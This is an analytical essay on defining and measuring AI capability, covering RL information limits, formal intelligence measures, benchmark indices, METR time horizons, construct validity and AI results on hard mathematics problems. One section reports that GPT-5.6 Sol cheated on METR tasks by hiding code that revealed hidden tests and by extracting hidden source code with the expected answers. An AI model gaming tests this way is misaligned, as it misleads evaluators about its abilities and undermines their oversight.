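Other researchers have reported that longer pretraining can do harm. Chen and colleagues cite "Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune", a 2025 paper by Jacob Springer and colleagues, among several findings that a better predictor isn't always a better starting point. They also cite experiments by Feng Chen and colleagues in which success over many attempts sometimes declined as pretraining went on.

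### Measuring the later stages

The standard chart for pretraining plots loss against computation. Charts for reinforcement learning usually plot a success rate instead, and the shape of the curve depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) rose steadily from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten as the model runs out of problems to solve. Bits per byte have the same meaning for every text, but a one-point gain in success rate on one set of problems doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on another.

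Yue and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. The gap was 42.6 to 43.9 points for six reinforcement-learning methods, so none came close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable. The measure uses the base model as a ceiling, which makes little sense in a case like *AuXSpec*, where the trained model performed well above its starting point.

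The philosopher Toby Ord measured the later stages of training by how much information they supply. In pretraining, each token supplies up to 16 bits at the start and, by his estimate, about 3 bits near the end, when most tokens have become predictable. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes a whole solution and receives at most one bit. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per solution to AIME problems in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At 10,000 tokens per solution, the reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining does near its end. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

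A pass-or-fail result gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate the average is 0.29 bits, and a problem the model never solves gives it no information.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is much more useful than other information. Much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a comment on a website, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of the ability gained. Measured in bits, post-training looks almost as minor as it did in Barak's count of training steps, yet it can turn a model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts into one that solves it nearly every time.

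The estimate may be more informative about breadth. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so a gain on one test used to come with gains in untested areas. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the trained tasks and much less elsewhere. If so, a higher benchmark score is now weaker evidence of a model's general ability. Yang's results are a small test of this. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and most had little or no physics in their reinforcement learning. On physics problems, they gained an average of 2.6 points from reliability and 1.7 from finishing.

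## Defining capability by a set of tasks

Post-training mostly changes what a model can do, not how well it predicts general text, so it seems natural to define capability directly by tasks. Applying this definition to a model requires deciding which tasks count, how to weight them, how often the model must succeed, and what time, tools and help it gets. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the ranking of two models.

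### When one model can do everything another can

Under dominance, the simplest ordering, model A is at least as capable as model B if A can do every task that B can. Dominance doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it leaves most pairs of models unranked. A single task that only B can do prevents A from ranking above B, even if A does better on a thousand others.

A longer list of tasks makes this worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that dominance never ranks one agent above another if the tasks include every computable environment. If two agents would act differently at some point, one environment leads them to that point, then gives the first agent the highest reward forever and the second nothing. Another environment does the reverse, so each agent beats the other somewhere. Dominance is therefore useful only with a limited list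 of tasks, which someone has to choose.

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a post on the blog of the Poggio laboratory at MIT, tries to do without a list of tasks by having models test each other. Model B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or model A imitating B, and then guesses which it was. If B guesses right only slightly more than half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B, because A can do everything B does, as far as B can detect.

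Mitropolsky states that any two agents are comparable in this way, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. If only A knows Finnish and only B can do geometry, each can unmask the other with one question, and neither ranks above the other. It is also uncertain whether A ranks at least level with C if A ranks at least level with B and B with C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a modified test and for agents that meet special conditions. The test also rewards mimicry. A model that can't suppress its own writing style would not rank at least level with a much weaker model that writes differently.

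### Weights and pass marks

When two models are each better at different tasks, ranking them overall requires weighting the tasks. For example, if model A succeeds in 90% of its attempts at one task and 40% at another, while model B succeeds in 60% and 80%, which model ranks higher depends on how much weight each task gets.

| Rule | A | B | More capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 70 | B |
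| Average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 75 | 66 | A |
| Tasks done at least 50% of the time | First | Both | B |
| Tasks done at least 70% of the time | First | Second | Neither |
| Tasks done at least 85% of the time | First | None | A |

A moves ahead once the first task has more than four sevenths of the weight. The last three rows use dominance and need no weights, but the result still depends on what success rate counts as being able to do a task. A 50% success rate may be enough for writing programs that a computer can check but far too low for giving medical advice.

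The time and tools a model is given matter just as much. In Yang's study, for example, a higher token limit greatly improved the models' scores on the selected problems. Some writers would leave such limits out of the definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human. That seems right about intelligence, but a test needs some limit, and the limit affects which tasks the model completes.

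Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, often amount to a list of tasks with a pass mark. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This covers only paid work and suggests weighting tasks by their economic value, but it doesn't specify which humans, and "most" could mean 51% or 95%. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more exact definition with ten abilities, including mathematics, long-term memory, and reading and writing, each worth 10% of the total. Under these weights, a model that can't form lasting memories could still score 90%, although it might be unable to hold down a job.

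### Averaging over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a list by including every task a computer could set. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. For example, a game might toss two coins each round and pay a dollar if the agent has guessed the number of heads. An agent's universal intelligence is

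Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in that program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. With this weighting, agents that, on average, expect simple patterns score higher.

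The resulting ranking strongly favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it is useless in every environment except chess. A trivial program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher.

One objection is that nobody can compute the score, since no algorithm finds the shortest program in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They prefer to define the ideal and accept that tests only approximate it. The same reasoning counts against defining capability as a score on any fixed benchmark. *An Approximation of the Universal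 Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes an attempt to build a usable test from the formula, which it says is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The weights are a more serious problem because K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the reference machine, roughly the choice of programming language. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change how agents rank, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

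Leike and Hutter later showed how bad the effect can be. In one construction, 99.9% of the weight falls on a single environment that pays the maximum reward forever if the agent's first action is the right one, and nothing otherwise. Every agent that starts with this action therefore scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. They also prove that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. They accept that such choices are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate into a standard one still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

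Simple environments dominate the score even on a sensible machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. Repairing a large program or translating a novel would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could excel at both and barely raise its score.

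*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it isn't obvious why it should also determine which tasks matter.

### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, argue that a claim of intelligence is meaningful only relative to a stated evaluator. They borrow the idea from the theory of pseudorandom numbers. For example, a coin toss is fair if the person calling it can only watch, but not if that person has sensors and a computer that can work out how the coin will land.

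In their framework, a capability is a probability distribution over acceptable responses to each query. The evaluator questions a black box that contains either the model or an ideal source drawing its answers from that distribution, and then accepts or rejects it. The model passes if

|P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the ideal source)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If the evaluator accepts the ideal source 98% of the time and the model 95% of the time, the model passes with ε at 0.05 and fails with ε at 0.02. Murty and colleagues treat intelligence as the ability to learn many such capabilities. Their full definition therefore applies to the procedure that trains the model, which must very probably produce a passing model for every capability in a stated class.

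A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator in this framework because it draws stored questions and checks the answers, so a model can pass by learning shortcuts. The evaluator's resources also have to grow with the model's. A model can't establish its own intelligence by grading its own answers, because an evaluator derived from the trained model isn't independent of it.

The framework makes people state their assumptions, but it doesn't help them choose an evaluator. Two evaluators can disagree about which model has a capability, and both verdicts are valid under the framework. The formula also penalises all differences from the ideal source, including harmless ones. If a question has many acceptable answers and the model always gives the same one, an evaluator that repeats the question can tell the model from the ideal source, even though the model's answer would be fine for a user.

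### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions in the way people usually talk about intelligent models, and argue that evaluation needs only the first, that a system should do well on many tasks (generality). The other two are that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability) and that one underlying property explains success (realism).

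In their illustration, three engineers build robots for sport. The first trains a robot on handball, badminton and polo together, and it can play all three. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so its robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails to find one, because the sports make incompatible demands. The example is a little unfair to the second engineer, whose fixed set leaves out a sport that all three robots were meant to play.

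Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q. But choosing Q means choosing how much weight each task gets. With the invented scores above, A is more general if the first task comes up 70% of the time, and B is more general if both tasks are equally common.

They also criticise any measure that depends only on an average, which seems to include this one, because a model that fails trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. They therefore add a measure of generality from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It is defined as 1/S, where S is the spread of the curve of success against difficulty. Models score higher if their success is concentrated on easier tasks and then drops sharply as difficulty increases.

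By that formula, a model that can do every task up to difficulty 1 and none harder has a generality of 3.5. A model that can do every task up to difficulty 10 has a generality of 0.11, although it can do everything the first can and far more. The measure indicates how predictable a model's failures are, but it doesn't measure how much the model can do.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

The scales that people use in practice take their weights from data. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks with a method similar to the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. A program looks for the values that make

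expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

come closest to the observed scores. A model with C = 2 should get 73% on a benchmark with D = 1 and a = 1, and 27% on an equally steep one with D = 3. The method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, provided that other models link the benchmarks. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a model with twice the index is not twice as capable.

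The formula assumes that one number per model is enough, so a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. A's scores of 90 and 40 and B's scores of 60 and 80 don't fit this assumption, so the method has to treat the disagreement as error. Curves of this kind also measure success in log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, and averaging log-odds can rank models differently from averaging percentages. With equal weights, A and B each average exactly ln(6)/2, or about 0.90, so the same four scores that put A ahead under one method and B ahead under another are tied under this one. Epoch's own fit is more elaborate than this average.

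Even a very good fit wouldn't show that a single ability produces the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human tests in 1916. Suppose each test requires a random half of a large set of small, independent skills. Any two tests then share about half of their skills, so people's scores on them correlate at about 0.5 even though no general ability exists. Dhar and colleagues likewise suggest that models' scores correlate because tasks make overlapping demands.

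### Tasks measured by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a task takes people as its measure of difficulty. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it sets a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

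where t is the time a person needs and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h has an even chance of success. It refers to human working time, and the model itself may be much faster. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Requiring 80% success would therefore cut its horizon from four hours to one.

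Unlike the Epoch index, the horizon has units that anyone can understand. But the tasks are all in software, and the result depends on what METR counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
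| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

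The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did exactly the same things in both cases. Transformer notes that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so it is not a neutral compromise, and it makes the interval extremely wide.

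METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that this changed none of its conclusions.)

The model succeeded at these tasks if the goal was to make the hidden tests pass, but failed if the goal was to write a program that works. An employer who wanted the program would count the attempts as failures, as METR's standard rule does. However, the task definition concerns what a model can do, and a failed attempt shows only what it did. The model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low even by METR's standards. Changing the instructions might help show whether it could, since METR believes that prompts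 and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

### Whether benchmarks test the abilities they are named for

People usually report a benchmark score as a measure of "reasoning" or "coding ability" rather than as success on those particular questions. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it supports such a claim. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

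About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Even when a test's subject is clear, the choice of questions can make its scores misleading. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it performs on problems with larger numbers.

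Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators describe it as a test of reasoning, but it also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons correctly and then makes a multiplication mistake gets no credit. The creators gave their own model a calculator, so scores from testers who don't will measure something slightly different. Bean and colleagues suggest having the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, for the scoring program to evaluate. They also cite a test in which models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into the training text. They still consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but doubt that its scores measure logical reasoning in general.

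The review counts what the papers reported, so it doesn't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement between the two reviews was only moderate.

One reply to such criticism is that a benchmark doesn't need to measure anything beyond its tasks. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, and Legg and Hutter remark that this is less facetious than it sounds. If capability is likewise defined by tasks, the complaint about contested definitions no longer applies, because there is no hidden ability to define. The complaint about the choice of questions remains, because a few hundred school problems can represent the millions left out only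 if they are a fair sample.

Other researchers still assume that a hidden ability underlies the scores, and they look for evidence of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for two patterns. Scores on tests of the same ability, such as the many benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If mathematics scores correlated just as strongly with general knowledge scores, there would be little reason to think that the mathematics tests measured anything specific to mathematics. This check is hard to apply to language models because a larger model trained on more text tends to be better at nearly everything, and abilities that always improve together are difficult to tell apart.

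## Mathematical problems as the measure of capability

Anyone who defines capability by tasks has to choose the tasks, and developers have long favoured mathematics. A program can often check the answers, so grading them doesn't require human judgement. Problems can range in difficulty from school arithmetic to unsolved questions, and experts can keep writing new ones that no model has seen. Long solutions also expose unreliability, because a single uncorrected mistake can invalidate a proof.

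The same properties make mathematics easy to train on, because a checking program can supply the reward for reinforcement learning millions of times. Developers can therefore train a model most heavily on the ability they use to measure its capability.

### From school problems to research problems

GSM8K, which appeared in 2021, contains about 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps. MATH, from the same year, contains 12,500 competition problems, and the best language models solved only about 7% of them at first. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says GSM8K was still the standard test for new models in 2024. He says MATH then replaced it for a short time, followed by AIME and then the US olympiad, which requires full proofs.

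In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), working within the competition's time limits and without internet access or other tools. Three former IMO winners graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year below 20%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had said a month earlier that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

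Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems, to be much harder. Models solved less than 2% of them when the benchmark was introduced in November 2024. Tier 4, the hardest part, followed in July 2025 with research-level problems, and the best score at launch was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3% that month and most other leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, on which Claude Fable 5 scored about 88%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the one remaining Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

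A test can no longer rank the best models once they score nearly 100% on it. OpenAI gave this as its reason for turning to unsolved problems. These problems also have no published solutions that a model could have memorized.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

Many of the first attempts used problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand. The early claims were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers missed by Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems. Models did solve some of the problems soon afterwards, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database of attempts from January 2026 in which only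 1 to 2% succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

A much stronger result came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outsiders still couldn't tell how often such attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the weaknesses of this kind of evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human help. Part of a solution may already be in the literature, and nobody compares different models on the same problems.

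Their benchmark fixes the problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He required that a human's solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours.

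GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various settings, and it solved three more problems. The easiest to explain is Erdős's problem 1, which concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The problem is to find how small the largest number in such a set can be. For n = 4, the set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, so the largest number can be 7. Erdős raised the question in 1931 and conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that this conjecture is false.

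The extra attempts show how much the score depends on the budget.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so the official result of two was probably not luck. But every success on the other three problems cost more than $300. One of these came in the official run, which had set the limit using the wrong prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. Most of the remaining problems got between two and five attempts, 172 in all, and every attempt failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, so the low score isn't simply due to a lack of trying.

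Writing a proof in Lean takes a lot of work beyond finding the argument. The proof about points one unit apart took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives this example and warns that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it. A score of 3% may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability.

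The set was already much less of a challenge by the autumn. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it isn't a score for any model.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

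Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

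Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

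Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems suggests a success rate of about 9%. This is a rough guide, because a group can contain several results, some results are partial, and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also regards the claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent as unverified until outsiders can repeat it. These doubts concern how often the model succeeds and how much help it had. They don't affect the validity of results with sound Lean proofs.

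### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an even more famous problem. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with an internal version of Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day.

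No human fully understands the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so he looked for a substitute and found a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he isn't yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

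This is extremely strong evidence of what Claude and a very good mathematician can do together. It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, since nobody has reported whether Claude would have chosen the same approach on its own. Epoch's two official solutions are far less famous, but no human guided the model towards them.

### Leaked problems, faulty problems and lucky answers

A high score on a fixed set of problems may partly reflect memorization. When Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K in 2024, some families of models did noticeably worse on them than on the originals, but the strongest models did only slightly worse.

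FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. It solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others, while cheating would produce the opposite pattern. The sample is very small, but the results give no reason to think that leaked solutions explain the model's score.

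A model can't memorise a complete solution to an open problem until somebody publishes one, but solving the problem doesn't necessarily take a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell such a change from a new idea.

Errors in FrontierMath problems were more common than Epoch AI had estimated. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* said that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. The corrected version in 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems and kept 338 problems, 12 fewer than before. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed broadly the same, so the old scores were too low but still compared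 the models fairly well. Part of the rise from about 5% to 97.6% comes from the change in the test, although the correction can't plausibly account for most of it.

A model can also reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, which a test that checks only final answers will miss. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' full proofs for the 2025 US olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the marks and every other model got less than 5%, although several did well in competitions that require only a numerical answer. This gap closed a few months later with OpenAI's gold-medal proofs.

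Grading proofs by hand takes a lot of work, and confidently written proofs can mislead a model's own developers. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions that the setters had solved without publishing the solutions. At least five attempts were probably correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. For a second round, the organisers needed thirty referees to judge 39 submissions from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

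Lean removes most of this work, but it checks only the formal proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports their finding that the code doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem. If so, the model succeeded at the task, but the paper is poor evidence of how it did so.

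### Whether mathematical ability carries over

The argument for using mathematics to measure general capability is that hard problems require skills that other work also requires. A solver has to plan, keep track of a long argument, notice when an approach is failing and try another. A model that has learned to do this in mathematics may also be able to do it in engineering or law.

A specialised system can solve difficult mathematical problems without being able to do other kinds of tasks. The Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, keeps a history of the language that includes Google DeepMind's silver-medal performance at the 2024 IMO and Harmonic's mathematical system, Aristotle. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for formal proofs but can't write a letter or plan a journey.

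The later results come mostly from general models. OpenAI stresses that the model behind the unit-distance result was general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. Its generality makes it reasonable to expect other abilities, but the mathematical result isn't evidence of them, so they have to be tested separately.

A better test is to train a model on mathematics and see what else improves. Maggie Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning on tests of mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. For most of the models that had improved in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

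Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Fine-tuning on worked solutions often made the model worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning generalised well. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why it damaged other skills.

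So the answer depends on the training method, and a mathematics score alone doesn't show which method the developer used. The experiment also used only one fairly small model. The small physics gains in Yang's study don't settle the question, because the study couldn't separate the effect of training on mathematics from that of the other training.

Most work can't be checked as easily and reliably as mathematics. If reinforcement learning improves models fastest where answers are easy to check, mathematics will be one of the first fields in which they excel, and their success there will overstate their progress elsewhere. Models should then improve next at software, where they have already made a great deal of progress. The evidence here isn't enough to determine how far they lag in other fields.

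### The charge of changing the test

People who take the mathematical results as evidence of great intelligence often accuse sceptics of changing their standards whenever models meet them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and now calls the models superhuman at solving open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, remembers people gloating about how bad language models were at mathematics. Critics who dismiss every test as soon as a model passes it are no longer treating tests as evidence. If they counted failure at arithmetic as evidence against intelligence, they should count success at research in its favour.

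The complaint is fair against someone who does that, but passing a test can also show that the test measured less than people thought. Many people once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won and could do nothing else, so the sensible conclusion was that chess doesn't require broad intelligence. Nobody could have been certain of that until a machine won.

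When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, a contributor to a Lean community (2024) discussion wrote that an AI with a very high score would be like one that beats top humans at Go. That prediction has held up well, since the models have exceptional skill in one field. Someone who said in 2024 that such a score would prove general intelligence should now either accept that Astra has it or admit to having misjudged the test. It would be dishonest to demand more without explaining why the old standard was wrong.

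Bloom's part in the Erdős benchmark is a good example of changing a test openly. He had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress because many were obscure and easy. He then chose harder ones and stated in advance what a solution would be worth, and by that standard the 17 solutions in the list matter.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who defines capability by tasks. A model that proves a theorem is capable of proving it, regardless of what anyone said beforehand. The dispute is about what else the model can do, which someone using this definition would have to test directly.

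### Claims that the results support by themselves

A sound Lean proof of an open problem shows that the system that produced it could solve the problem with the time, money and human help it had. Since no solution existed to copy, the proof also refutes the view that language models can only repeat solutions from their training text. The proofs of problem 1 and the Riemann Hypothesis are stronger evidence of capability, because strong mathematicians had tried to solve both for generations. They support djbinder's word "superhuman" for at least some open problems, though Alpöge was a partner in one of the proofs.

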